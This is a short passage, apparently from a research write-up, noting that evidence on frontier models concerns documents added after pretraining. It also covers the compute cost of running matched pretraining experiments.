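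All the frontier evidence concerns documents added after pretraining, and neither company has published a matched run with the same documents spread through pretraining from the start. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor-hours, or roughly $35,000 of computing time. A matched pair at Beam's size would require two full pretraining runs, with only one seed for each.
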